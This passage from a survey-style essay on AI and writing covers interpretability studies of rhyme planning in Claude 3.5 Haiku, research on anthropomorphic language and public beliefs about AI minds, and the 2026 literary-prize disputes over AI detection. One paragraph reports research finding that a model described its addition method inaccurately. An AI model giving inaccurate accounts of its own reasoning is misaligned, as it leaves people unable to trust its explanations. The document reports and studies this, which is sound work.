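*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports the most negative result, from tests on four still smaller models. When Jacopin forced a word in at the line break, it became the *first* word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme did not change. Jacopin calls this "a boundary condition rather than a refutation", which seems right. Maar and colleagues had found that interfering at the line break worked well only in the models with 9 and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), while interfering at the last word before the break worked in every size they tried. Jacopin's tests on whole lines changed only the line break, so they could have missed a plan stored one word earlier.

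The experiments are strong evidence against the claim that a language model chooses each word without regard for what comes later. Some models choose a rhyme early, and larger ones do so more reliably, though how much of the line they build around it is still disputed. In the carrot couplet, the ending "rabbit" also fit the carrot and the hunger. If understanding means keeping track of how things relate and using that to reach a goal, then Claude 3.5 Haiku understood a little about rabbits. Some people would say that only a creature that has encountered a rabbit can understand rabbits, and experiments on rhyme won't change their view.

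The experiments do not settle whether the model experiences anything. A route planner also fixes a destination and works out the turns that lead there, and few people think it has feelings. Researchers could swap "rabbit" for "green" and get an equally fluent line, but this does not rule out experience, since surgeons can change what a patient says by stimulating the brain of someone who still has feelings.

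The same research makes Turing's remedy of questioning the machine about its sonnet look less dependable. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, as schools teach. It had actually estimated the sum and worked out the last digit separately, then combined the two. Its explanation was a good imitation of how people explain addition. A model asked why it chose "rabbit" could give an equally good answer that has as little to do with what happened at the line break.

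In 1949 Jefferson demanded that a machine write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Researchers can now test a small part of what causes a model's poem by changing features inside the model and seeing how the poem changes. They recognized the "rabbit" feature because it was active on text about rabbits. A feature active on text about grief would be just as easy to find, but nobody knows how to tell whether the model feels any grief when that feature is active.

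## Does the wording of coverage change what people expect of AI?

Most people get their ideas about AI poetry from headlines, advertisements and their own chats with AI. Critics of phrases like "disturbingly humanlike" worry that such wording leads people to expect the wrong things of AI.

There is decent evidence that journalists and companies describe machines in human terms, and that many people think of AI in human terms. The worry is that the descriptions cause the beliefs, but the evidence for that is weaker. The two observations could both be true even if the descriptions affected nobody, for instance if people got their ideas from using chatbots and journalists talked the way everyone else does. Telling people what an AI is or wants can change how they see it, but changing only the wording seems to do very little, at least in one sitting.

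### "He" or "it"

*AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) uses pronouns to measure how far a sentence presents a machine as a person. English speakers mostly use "he" and "she" for people and "it" for things, and the rest of a sentence often indicates which kind of noun fits.

One of their examples is "The machine learning model will start to become aware of the visual world." Software removes the machine, which leaves a gap followed by "will start to become aware of the visual world". A language model built for filling gaps then estimates how likely each pronoun is to go there. The score is a natural logarithm:

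AnthroScore = ln (probability of a human pronoun / probability of "it" or "its")

If the human pronouns got a total of 30% and "it" got 10% (invented figures), the ratio would be 3 and the score would be ln 3, or about 1.1. A score of 0 means a person and a thing would fit the gap equally well, and a negative score means a thing would fit better. In a random sample of sentences about algorithms, models and the like, the average score was −3.28, which makes "it" about 27 times as likely as a human pronoun. Most technical writing about machines therefore isn't especially humanizing.

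Cheng and colleagues scored about 600,000 research abstracts from 2007 to 2023 for humanizing language, along with the headlines and opening lines of 13,719 news articles that cited the papers. The news scored higher than the abstracts, both overall and in each of the ten largest research categories. Verbs typical of high-scoring news sentences included "say", "hire", "beat" and "fool". The abstracts became more humanizing over the period, but the headlines showed no significant rise. These results support the complaint that journalists humanize machines more than researchers do, but not the complaint that headlines keep getting worse. Part of the gap may be stylistic, because high-scoring sentences tend to be more casual and emotional, and headlines have to be lively.

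The score also has flaws that matter for poems. A sentence saying that large language models "don't actually think" scores high because thinking is something people do, even though the sentence denies that the models do it. A sentence crediting DeepMind with models that can mimic human cognition scores low. "A robot wrote this entire article" should also score high, and "The poem is disturbingly humanlike" should score low because "humanlike" describes things that aren't human. These last two are predictions from the formula, not published scores. A researcher who used AnthroScore on coverage of machine verse would probably detect statements that a machine wrote the text but miss many expressions of amazement at how human it seems.

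Journalists may be copying some of this language from researchers. "Natural language understanding" has been a standard name for part of the field for decades. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) uses a simpler version of the score, which counts an abstract if at least one of its sentences suits a person better than a thing. The share of such abstracts rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers that mention large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%.

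### Selling a "chain of thought"

In *Where is my Glass Slipper?* (2025), a review of research on AI poetry, Anastasios Pagiaslis, who teaches marketing at the University of Nottingham, objects to AI companies advertising their products as having a "chain of thought" or human-like creativity. He compares this to hair-care marketing, which uses metaphors to present products as living things that need nourishment. He thinks these metaphors help customers understand and trust complicated software, but also hide its limits and raise hopes that it can't meet. He expects disenchantment once the novelty wears off.

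That argument is plausible, but Pagiaslis doesn't count the metaphors in a sample of advertisements or test them on customers. Researchers also used "chain of thought" to mean having a model write out its intermediate steps before the term was of much use in marketing. In his review, Pagiaslis reports that "some" people have described GPT-4's poetry as "disturbingly humanlike", but he doesn't endorse that description. He admits that he used AI in writing the review.

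### An uncle who is right half the time

Myra Cheng, the Stanford computer scientist who led the work on AnthroScore, also helped lead a large survey of how Americans picture AI. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked about a thousand people a month, in twelve of the months between May 2023 and August 2024, to complete the sentence "AI is like" and explain their answer. They sorted most of the nearly 11,800 usable metaphors into twenty groups. The table shows nine of the groups.

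| AI is like | Share of answers | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | 10% | No clear change |
| A brain | 10% | No clear change |
| A search engine | 9% | Fell |
| An assistant | 8% | Rose |
| A computer | 7% | Fell |
| A teacher | 3% | Rose |
| A friend | 2% | Rose |
| A god | 1% | Rose |
| A thief | 0.5% | No clear change |

The researchers used AnthroScore to identify humanizing metaphors in the answers. "AI is a teacher" counts as humanizing because "He is a teacher" is much more likely than "It is a teacher". Humanizing metaphors became 34% more common over the period. A measure of warmth, based on how close the words in an answer are to words like "friendly" and "kind", rose by 41%, while the matching measure of competence fell by 8%.

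People came to describe AI as more like a person, but not as more capable. One respondent, for example, compared it to an uncle who has a lot to say, doesn't understand the context and is right half the time.

It also isn't clear how much these answers reflect what people believe about AI. The survey asked for a metaphor, so someone who says that AI is like a teacher may only mean that it explains things. Asking people directly is a better way to find out whether they think AI has a mind.

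### Does it take feelings to write a book?

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers. The survey defined subjective experience as the ability to perceive and feel things from a single point of view, such as seeing something or being in pain. The typical member of the public gave a 5% chance that some AI system already had it, and the typical researcher gave 1%. The public's average was 16%, because a minority gave much higher figures. Both groups thought it more likely than not that some AI system would have it by 2100.

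Other surveys seem to find much more belief. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, a 2026 review, cites one in which most American participants credited language models with at least some consciousness. The two results may be closer than they sound, because a survey that counts every answer above "definitely not" could count someone who gives a 5% chance as a believer. Neither result suggests that most people are confident that chatbots feel things.

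People also distinguish between thinking and feeling in AI. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) treat belief in an AI's emotions or consciousness as separate from belief in its ability to reason and plan. In an experiment described below, Americans without special knowledge of AI rated its mental capacities on a scale from 1 to 7, giving an average of 4.6 for cognitive capacities such as remembering and reasoning, but only 1.75 for emotional ones.

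In Dreksler's survey, most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to match people at writing complex books. Most researchers didn't think so, for this or any other task on the list, including being a judge or a therapist. Someone who holds the public's view and then admires a novel by a machine has to give up the view or conclude that the machine feels something. Someone who holds it and is also sure that machines feel nothing will conclude that they can't write a good novel. News about a model's feelings can therefore affect what readers think of its abilities, and vice versa, even when a journalist meant to write about only one of them.

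Beliefs about creativity seem to matter less to how people react to a given text. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025), a study of AI writing tools, found that people who thought AI could be creative on its own were more comfortable reading its text, found it more human and trusted it more. But this belief explained less than 1% of the variation in each reaction. In the haiku study with Japanese students, Oddi and colleagues suspected that readers were relying on outdated ideas of what AI writing looks like. They didn't find out whether the students got those ideas from the press or from older chatbots.

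### The AI as artist and as tool

In October 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait generated by image software, for $432,500, more than forty times its estimate. The auction house had announced that the portrait "is not the product of a human mind". Obvious, a Paris art collective, had selected, printed and marketed the picture. It kept all the money, though it seems to have reused, with few changes, code written by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old.

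Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, tested whether this kind of language affects who gets the credit. About 320 people read a short account of how an AI artwork was made. In some versions a human artist used the AI as a tool, and in others an AI artist acted on its own. The work then either sold at a prestigious auction or broke copyright law. Participants rated how responsible everyone was and divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the people involved.

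Readers of the version with the AI artist held the AI more responsible and the human artist less so. They also gave a smaller share of the money to the artist and more to the technologist who developed the algorithm. The artist still ranked first in both versions. If this carries over to poetry, naming code-davinci-002 as the author of *I Am Code* took some credit from the friends who prompted it and gave some to OpenAI's engineers.

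The experiment by Epstein and colleagues is evidence that a description can change opinions, but it may not have worked by making the AI seem human. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, the AI-artist version raised ratings of the AI's human qualities by about 0.3 standard deviations and changed the artist's share of the money by about 0.6. It would be odd for the second effect to be twice as large if it came only from seeing the AI as more human. Participants may instead have believed what they read about who did the work. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that their AI artist both acted more independently and was described in more human language, so the experiment can't separate the two.

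### Telling people what a chatbot is

Three years later, a group from MIT and Arizona State University varied what they told people about a mental health support chatbot before they used it (Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn, 2023, *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*). They told some users that the chatbot was empathetic and others that it was manipulative, and gave the rest a neutral description. According to Zewe's MIT News article, *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, these prior beliefs significantly affected how trustworthy, empathetic and effective people found the chatbot, and how they interacted with it. ASU News presented this as advice in *Friend or foe?*: "AI is your friend. Just keep telling yourself that."

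This experiment comes closer than the art experiment to holding the machine fixed. In each of the three groups, about half the people talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3 and half to a version of ELIZA, so the mix of machines was the same whatever people had been told. But a chatbot responds to what people type, and a user who expects manipulation will probably type different things. Some of the difference in ratings could reflect conversations that really did go worse, which can't happen with a printed poem. Calling a chatbot manipulative is also a much stronger claim about a machine's motives than most headlines make.

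A more recent experiment used short videos, which are closer to ordinary media. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), Princeton researcher Allison Chen, with Kim and other colleagues, made three videos about language models, each under five minutes long, with the same narrator and much of the same script. One explained the models as machines, one presented them as tools, and one presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own. The 470 participants watched one video or none, then rated how far they thought language models had each of forty mental capacities.

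People who saw the companion video rated both cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62) about half a point higher on the seven-point scale than everyone else did. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the video, so viewers were inferring others that it had not mentioned. A second experiment with 604 people found the same effect nine months later.

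A short video can make people see more of a mind in a language model. The change is modest, though, and an average of 2.15 out of 7 still means most viewers doubted that the models have emotions. The companion video also didn't increase trust, as Pagiaslis's account of marketing would predict. Its viewers trusted the models' output less than viewers of the tool video did (4.31 against 4.77).

### Changing only the words

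All three experiments changed both the wording and what people learned about the AI. A journalist choosing between "the model writes" and "the model generates" usually changes less. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined choices of this size and is the most direct test so far.

Between January and May 2026, researchers gave American readers seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests videos and purchases. They had edited each packet into a humanizing version and a plain one with the same content. For example, people read that nobody fully understands either "how they think and make the decisions they do" (humanizing) or "the mechanisms behind them" (plain). Before and after reading, people answered questions about who is to blame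 when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

The wording made little or no difference to the 718 people who read these packets. The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect", so the result is positive evidence that any immediate effect is small. Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe from AI, and their views shifted substantially. They also used more humanizing language when asked to describe a conversation with a chatbot. A single reading session can therefore change people's views, but in this experiment the change came from the articles' content rather than from humanizing language. Hou and colleagues cite two earlier experiments, from 2024 and 2025, in which humanizing or trust-related wording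 also didn't change people's overall judgments of AI products.

This is evidence against the idea that a few human verbs mislead readers. It applies less to threatening descriptions. Audible advertised *I Am Code* with a remark about "AI wanting to kill me", which is a claim about danger, and claims about danger did affect readers here.

Hou and colleagues asked about blame, jobs and safety, but not about whether AI understands, feels or creates. Chen's group did ask about minds, but changed the message along with the words, so neither experiment shows whether wording alone changes belief in a machine's mind. Hou and colleagues also excluded people who did poorly on a reading test, and people who read eight pages carefully may react differently from people who see only a headline. Their experiment measured the effect of a single session. A shift too small to detect after one article could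 add up over hundreds of them or fade by the next day, and nobody has followed readers long enough to find out.

### What people learn from using chatbots

Some evidence suggests that direct experience with AI shapes people's expectations more than press coverage does. ELIZA's users hadn't grown up with coverage of chatbots, and some still credited the program with understanding. More recently, *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* reports that people who were more familiar with AI credited it with more consciousness. In the metaphor study, how often people used AI was the strongest predictor of whether they trusted it and wanted to use it in future. Humanizing metaphors also predicted trust, but more weakly.

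A chatbot's own words may be more persuasive than anything written about it. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which people judged conversations with language models. Their impressions of consciousness depended more on whether the model reflected on itself and expressed emotion than on how much it seemed to know. The same cue made some people more inclined to see consciousness and others less. This fits the reception of *I Am Code*, whose most quoted poems feature a speaker describing its own misery.

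Still, none of this shows that using chatbots makes people believe the chatbots have minds. People who already think of AI as a sort of person may enjoy talking to it and so use it more. Cheng and colleagues say their survey can't determine which causes which. The timing doesn't help much either. Humanizing metaphors became more common while headlines had shown no clear trend, which would suggest that direct use matters more than headlines. But the research papers in the AnthroScore data stop in September 2023, only four months after the metaphor survey began.

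In the one experiment that compared people before and after they used a model's answers, people thought less of the model after using them. Chen's second group answered eight factual questions with help from an invented assistant called Theta. Among people who had seen the companion video, those who had already worked with Theta rated the cognitive capacities of language models at 5.41, against 5.83 for those who hadn't. The drop was similar among people who had seen the tool video. But the researchers had made three quarters of Theta's answers wrong, self-contradictory or both, so this mostly shows that working with a bad assistant lowers people's opinion of language models. A fluent and accurate assistant might have had the opposite effect.

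Direct use probably shapes people's expectations of AI more than coverage does today, at least among those who use chatbots a lot. That can't have been true in 2020, when few readers of The Guardian's robot column could try GPT-3. The headline and text were nearly all the evidence they had. Most of the experiments on wording came later, when participants already had experience and opinions of AI, so the results may underestimate how much the early coverage mattered.

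### "Autocomplete"

Sceptics' wording can mislead people too. "Autocomplete" fairly describes how a language model adds one token at a time, but it brings to mind a phone keyboard that suggests "you" after "thank". Someone picturing that would not have predicted that Claude 3.5 Haiku would come up with the rhyme "rabbit" before starting the line that ends with it, or that AI systems would prove long-open mathematical conjectures in 2026.

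People often use the word to argue that models don't feel anything. But if most of the public think that writing a complex book takes experience, many will also hear it as a claim that models can't write one. In the metaphor study, one respondent described AI as a computer that predicts the next word and has no understanding, and the software scored the answer as low in competence. That is only one answer, scored by its vocabulary, but it shows that a remark about how AI works can easily be taken as one about its ability.

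Low expectations of AI writing can make people easier to deceive. A reader who believes that machines can write only doggerel will take a moving letter from a stranger as proof that a person wrote it, which helps romance scammers. Telling people that machines can't write convincingly does little to protect them from the cheap, convincing text that OpenAI was worried about in 2019.

A plain mechanical explanation doesn't seem to do this damage. In Allison Chen and colleagues' first experiment, viewers of the machine video didn't rate the models' mental capacities any lower than people who saw no video did. They felt more positive about the models and more confident about using them. In the second experiment, viewers of the machine video were also better at resisting bad answers. They went along with Theta 57% of the time when it contradicted itself, compared with 62% for participants overall.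 The video explained neutrally how a language model produces text, and none of these experiments tested a dismissive message such as "It's just autocomplete."

None of these studies used a poem or a story. Researchers could print one unsigned poem by a language model under several captions, such as "The program confessed its loneliness", "The program continued a prompt about loneliness" and "Autocomplete produced some lines about loneliness". They could then ask readers, immediately and a month later, whether the program feels anything and whether it could write a good novel. They would need about 1,600 readers per caption to reliably detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two captions. They would also need a caption that read "The program is lonely", because "confessed" both describes the program in human terms and implies that it was lonely. Without that comparison,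 they couldn't tell whether readers had responded to the wording or had just believed the claim.

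## What happened when literary prizes faced suspicions of machine writing?

Most early arguments about machine writing were about how human a text sounded when everyone knew a program had produced it. In 2026 the loudest arguments were about stories and novels that writers had published under their own names. Readers said the prose sounded machine-written, and the writers had to persuade people that they had written it themselves.

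Publishers faced suspicions of machine writing before the prizes did. Hachette, which had sold *I Am Code* as the work of an AI in 2023, withdrew the British edition of the horror novel *Shy Girl* and canceled the American one after readers listed supposed signs of AI in it. Its author said that an editor she had hired for an earlier version had used AI. Around the same time, Kate Gilgan, who wrote an essay for The New York Times's "Modern Love" column, admitted using at least five AI products for "inspiration and guidance and correction". Vauhini Vara, who had written an essay with GPT-3 in 2021, recounts both episodes in The Atlantic's *The ‘Granta’ AI Fiction Scandal Changes Everything* (2026). She noticed that the authors in such cases had quickly conceded that AI was involved. The prizewinners in the two best-known cases of 2026 denied it.

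### "The Serpent in the Grove"

The Commonwealth Short Story Prize is for unpublished fiction from Commonwealth countries. According to The Free Press (2026), a team of readers and then five judges cut that year's 7,806 entries to 200, then to 25, then to five regional winners. On 12 May the British magazine Granta put the five stories on its website. Granta had published the winners since 2012 but had no say in choosing them. The Caribbean winner was "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, a 61-year-old from Trinidad and Tobago. The story follows a man who desires another woman and tries and fails to kill his wife.

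By 18 May, readers on X were harshly criticizing Nazir's story. Scroll.in reports that the writer and researcher Nabeel S. Qureshi picked out passages he considered typical of ChatGPT. Others shared the odder comparisons, such as "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink". Sharma Taylor, the judge for the Caribbean region, had called the same prose "precise yet richly evocative". Some readers ran the story through the AI detector Pangram, which labeled all of it AI-generated, and others found florid posts about AI's potential on Nazir's LinkedIn page. The posts are weak evidence that he used AI to write the story, because someone can admire AI and still write his own fiction.

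Pangram also flagged all of the story by the Maltese winner, John Edward DeMicoli, and part of the one by the Indian winner, Sharon Aruparayil. Aruparayil told The Atlantic that she had not used AI at any stage and had kept time-stamped drafts, though she declined to share them. The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, said that all the shortlisted writers had personally stated that they had not used AI.

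Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing, gave Nazir's story to the chatbot Claude. The reply was that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", but it also included a list of passages that did not fit the pattern. This was a poor test, because a chat model will produce a fluent answer whether or not it is good at the task. Rausing would have needed to know how often Claude gives the same verdict on stories written by people. Kevin Jared Hosein, who had won the Caribbean region in 2015, thought no software was necessary. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) quotes him telling readers "You have human eyes", and reports that he was livid at the Foundation for supporting Nazir. Nazir insisted that the story was his own work and later traced it to a childhood memory.

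The Foundation first checked by asking the winners again whether they had used AI. Its director general, Razmi Farook, told Vara that it had avoided detectors because they make mistakes and because using one would mean putting writers' work into an AI product without their permission. ThePrint's *Did an AI-written story win the Commonwealth Prize?* quotes the Foundation's view that, without a reliable tool, the prize "must operate on the principle of trust".

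The Foundation then examined drafts, time-stamped documents, notes and outlines, and concluded that the writers had not used AI to create the winning stories, according to a Bangladeshi newspaper report excerpted in Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026). On 30 June the Foundation named Nazir the overall winner, as Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) reported that day. Granta left the story online but ended its involvement in the prize and decided not to enter any more publishing partnerships in which it lacks editorial control.

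### "The Blue Fighter"

Brittle Paper's *Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza on Weathering the AI Controversy* (2026) reports that Kundizeza, a 37-year-old Zimbabwean, was named winner of the Caine Prize for African Writing on 6 October for "The Blue Fighter". In the story, a civil servant quits his job and spends his family's money on exotic fish while hyperinflation ruins the country. Kundizeza told the BBC the next day that he had got the idea from a poem by the South African writer Vangile Gantsho about her father's obsession with building fish tanks, and had added fictionalized details from his own life.

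By 11 October The Atlantic had published another article by Vara, "Yet Another Literary Prizewinner Seems to Be AI". Literary Hub's *Is It or Isn't It?* (2026) reports that, after the year's other scandals, an editor at The Atlantic put Kundizeza's story into Pangram, which flagged nearly all of it. The editor then asked Vara to investigate. The team checked every earlier Caine winner and some of Kundizeza's other writing, and Pangram labeled all of it fully human. Vara also did a close reading of the story and judged that its narrator "has all the personality of a chatbot".

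Kundizeza denied using AI. He responded to the comparison with his earlier work by saying that writers "don't produce work from a single fixed template" and may improve a good deal in five years, according to ABC News' *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (2026). A Zimbabwean linguist defended him on X, writing "That story sounds human," a remark much like one critics had once made in praise of a program.

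Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the prize's trustees, told Vara that she wanted "proof that does not come from a machine". The reviewers interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that had first published the story. An independent digital forensics investigator analyzed the drafts' metadata, which records when and how someone edited a file. The Caine Prize said in a statement on 11 November that the reviewers had found four Word drafts, representing up to 27 hours of writing and editing, and documents tracing the story from an idea in April 2025 to completion that June. The reviewers' account of the story's development also included "considerable communication" with the poet. They found no evidence of generative AI, so the award stood.

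Geoffrey Jefferson argued in 1949 that what matters about a sonnet is what caused it, and drafts are evidence of that, though imperfect. Editing time shows that somebody worked on a file, but not where each sentence first came from. The prize didn't include the drafts in its statement, so outsiders have to trust the people who saw them. Still, the reviewers had much more evidence than anyone who had read only the finished story. Nobody can prove that they never opened a chatbot, so a plausible history of the work is about the best evidence an accused writer can offer.

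For 2027, the prize will ask publishers and shortlisted writers for declarations about AI and give judges guidance on raising concerns. Kundizeza told NPR (*A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award*, 2026) that the decision was a huge relief, but some people were still "holding on to that Pangram".

### How a detector decides

In *AI can write prize-winning fiction. Now what?*, O'Sullivan (2026) concluded from the Nazir affair that reading a story is no longer enough to establish who wrote it. The blind-reading experiments also suggest this, so it is not surprising that accusers turned to software.

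Many early detectors used a language model to estimate how likely each word was given the words before it, and treated a long run of likely words as a sign of machine writing. In the invented example from the start of this history, a moon hanging over the "water" would look more machine-written than one hanging over the "invoice". People writing in a second language often use common words and simple constructions, so their prose is also predictable. In 2023 Stanford researchers found that many detectors consistently mistook writing by non-native English speakers for AI writing.

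Pangram, by contrast, uses a neural network trained on pairs of documents, one written by a person and the other by a language model on a similar subject and at a similar length. If the subjects didn't match, the network might learn to treat a subject, such as lighthouses, as a sign of machine writing. The developers also search large collections of human writing for documents that the network wrongly flags as machine-written, generate machine counterparts to them, and train it again on these hard cases.

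Pangram scores writing with a neural network, and nobody gives it a list of signs to look for. Its verdicts are hard to dispute because a writer can't see the reasons for a score. Ernest Davis's rule for spotting ChatGPT's poems was crude, but it was based on stanzas and rhymes, so anyone could see why it had flagged a poem.

The scores are also easy to misread. In October the Spanish newspaper El País reported that Pangram rated *Donde el agua trabaja*, a prizewinning novel by the Peruvian writer David Silva Rojas, "99 percent AI-generated". The figure is the share of the text that the software attributes to AI, not the probability that the accusation is true. Silva Rojas denied on Instagram that he had used AI, and Pangram attributed 84% of the denial to AI as well. On 6 November his publisher, Almadía, upheld the award after examining materials from him, but it didn't say what they were.

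Brunella Tipismana Urbano (2026), in *The Part About the Machines*, thinks the novel is bad and finds it hard to believe that he wrote it without AI, but she mainly criticizes the Latin American writers who replied that detectors don't work at all. Some shared screenshots of a detector attributing *Frankenstein* to AI, but these came from a different program, TextGuard, which wrongly flags human writing and then charges the user to "humanize" it. Others got machine-written text past Pangram and took this as proof that the detector was unreliable.

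The second group had confused false negatives, which are machine texts that a detector misses, with false positives, which are human texts that it flags. Only false positives lead to false accusations. In one of Pangram's latest internal tests on English, its detector missed 0.37% of machine texts and flagged 0.0090% of human texts, or about one in 11,000. Tipismana Urbano cites outside tests that support rates in this range. The false negative rate depends heavily on how someone produced the text. In the experiment with trained writers as judges, a detector caught nearly all the passages from ordinary chat models but missed nearly all of those from fine-tuned ones.

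### False accusations among 7,806 entries

Even a very low false positive rate can produce false accusations when thousands of texts are checked. Suppose the Commonwealth Foundation had run all 7,806 entries through a detector with Pangram's reported false positive rate, and people had written every one of them. The expected number of false positives is 7,806 × 0.00009, or about 0.7, with a roughly even chance of at least one. Across a hundred competitions of that size, the detector would wrongly flag about 70 writers.

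The reliability of a flag also depends on the share of entries written by machines, which nobody knows. The table uses two hypothetical shares, three false positive rates, and an assumed miss rate of 0.37% for machine-written stories.

| False positive rate | Human writers flagged | Flags that are wrong, if machines wrote 5% of entries | Flags that are wrong, if machines wrote 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
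| 0.009% | About 1 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 7 or 8 | 2% | 17% |
| 1% | 74 to 78 | 16% | 67% |

In the bottom right corner, two in three flags are false, even though the detector is right about 99% of the human writers. In the top row, nearly every flag is correct, but one writer in the competition is still falsely flagged.

The crucial question is therefore which row applies to literary short stories from Trinidad or Zimbabwe. We can't tell from a rate measured on English text in general, because a detector may do much worse on one kind of prose than it does on average. It might then misjudge several similar stories for the same reason, so two or three flags wouldn't be independent evidence.

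The Atlantic's check of earlier Caine winners is the best evidence that Pangram has no such weakness. The magazine told NPR that the detector had rated all 25 fully human. But if Pangram wrongly flagged one such story in twenty, it would still clear all 25 about 28% of the time. A Pangram scientist told Scroll.in that no Commonwealth winner from before 2025 appeared to be by AI either. Including those 65 or so stories lowers the chance of a clean record to about 1%, so an error rate that high is unlikely. An error rate of one in a hundred, more than a hundred times the company's figure, would still produce a clean record about 40% of the time. The older stories had also been public for years, so Pangram may have been trained on some of them as examples of human writing.

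These figures make it hard to attribute the flags on the 2026 winners to chance. They don't show that the writers lied, and in both competitions people who examined the drafts found that the writers hadn't used AI or found no evidence that they had. The two kinds of evidence conflict, and people outside the reviews can't resolve the conflict by running the finished stories through Pangram again. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, advises against accusing anyone on the basis of detectors alone, since "even the best are not always accurate". That advice seems right even at Pangram's own error rate. A flag is a good reason to ask for drafts, but The Atlantic published its suspicion before the prize had examined any.

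### Who gets checked

Many of the writers who faced accusations in 2026 were Black, and Wakatama told NPR that anybody who denies there is bias "is just lying". Kundizeza suggested that the software itself was biased against African writers. The evidence for this has weakened since 2023, because the Stanford study predates Pangram, and NPR reports that most studies of Pangram have found no false positives for non-native English writing. Those studies don't show whether Pangram is biased against Caribbean or Zimbabwean fiction, whose authors may have used English all their lives.

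Bias can also enter through the choice of whom to check. Suppose accusers test 10,000 novels by Black authors and none by white authors. Even if the detector is equally accurate for both groups and has Pangram's reported false-positive rate, they would expect to falsely accuse about one Black author and no white authors.

In France, an anonymous account on X accused the Haitian-Canadian novelist Thélyson Orélien of using AI to write *C'était ça ou mourir* on the day it won the Prix du roman Fnac. Orélien said that he had used AI only for research, though he admitted plagiarism in earlier work. In September the organizers of the Prix Goncourt, the most prestigious French literary award, investigated and dropped the novel from their longlist. His Canadian publisher, Boréal, cut ties with him in October after outside reviewers reportedly found traces of AI in the metadata of his working documents.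 Boréal said it still didn't know how much AI he had used. Diane de Vignemont (2026) argues in *The French Far Right Has Opened Pangram’s Box* that the campaign against him had a political purpose underneath its concern for literary integrity.

The politics is relevant to why people examined Orélien's novel and not somebody else's, but it doesn't settle whether he used AI, since an accuser with bad motives can still be right. In November, Brittle Paper reported that Philippe Jaenada had won the Goncourt and admitted the next day that he had used AI, and that people were asking about double standards.

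### Do prizes reward a postcolonial formula?

Some critics thought that who or what had written Nazir's story mattered less than why judges had liked it. Geeska's *How to read postcolonial writing* (2026) argues that literary institutions in London and New York expect fiction from formerly colonized countries to be lush, obscure and full of suffering. A language model asked for such a story would produce the most likely version, filled with landscape, poverty and endurance. According to the essay, if judges can't tell that version from original work, the model must have learned a formula that already existed.

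The essay supports this with the story of Amos Tutuola, a Nigerian novelist who asked his London publisher, Faber and Faber, to correct his "WRONG English". When Faber published *The Palm-Wine Drinkard* in 1952, the editors left the English alone because they took it for the authentic voice of a primitive writer. The essay argues that the Commonwealth judges made the same mistake, accepting as authentic an incoherence they would not have forgiven in a European writer. Some of the judges came from formerly colonized countries, but in its view this only shows how deeply ingrained the expectation is.

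Katy Waldman of The New Yorker found a different formula in the story. She speculated that Nazir might have asked a model for postcolonial fiction "worthy of a literary prize", and saw the clichés of melodrama in the story's violent husband and subjugated young bride. Ghosal doubts that a model could write melodrama at all, because her own research suggests to her that machine prose is emotionally flat. Geeska's essay calls the story close to unintelligible, while Waldman finds it too familiar. Both criticisms could be true if the sentences are obscure and the plot is conventional, but then it is less clear which of these qualities the judges are supposed to have rewarded.

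The Gambian writer ML Kejera took the accusation personally in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026). Kejera had been shortlisted for the prize in 2020 with a story about a Gambian woman who meets her country's former dictator at an American airport and considers punching him. Troubled by the idea that the story had been shortlisted because it was formulaic, Kejera reread it alongside every winning story since 2012.

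Most of the winners are literary fiction with little plot, in which characters reflect and miss people who are far away or dead. They also tend to reach their subject within two paragraphs. Kejera thinks this is because prizes and magazines ask first readers, often volunteers, to get through hundreds of stories quickly, so the readers come to favor stories whose scope they can grasp at once. The Commonwealth readers had to eliminate more than 97% of the entries before the judges saw any.

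But the stories varied a great deal, and Kejera decided that they could "hardly be called formulaic". One goes backward through the events that led an opium-addicted laborer in Singapore to suicide. In another, a bird takes the form of a woman. In a third, a mother chases a demon away from her newborn on the day the British are due to leave Guyana. The 2022 winner "The Last Diver on Earth" is science fiction.

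Kejera's reply is better supported than Geeska's essay because it draws on the prize's whole record, whereas the essay generalizes from one story and one judge's praise. But Kejera had a stake in the answer and gives impressions, not counts. Reading only the winners also can't show what the judges preferred, because the entries might have been even more varied, or all alike. To find out, someone would have to compare the winners with a random sample of the thousands of rejected stories. That comparison might well find that a hurried first reading narrows the range of stories, as Kejera suspects. If so, the same would probably be true of prizes for fiction from any region.

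### Writers who said they had used AI

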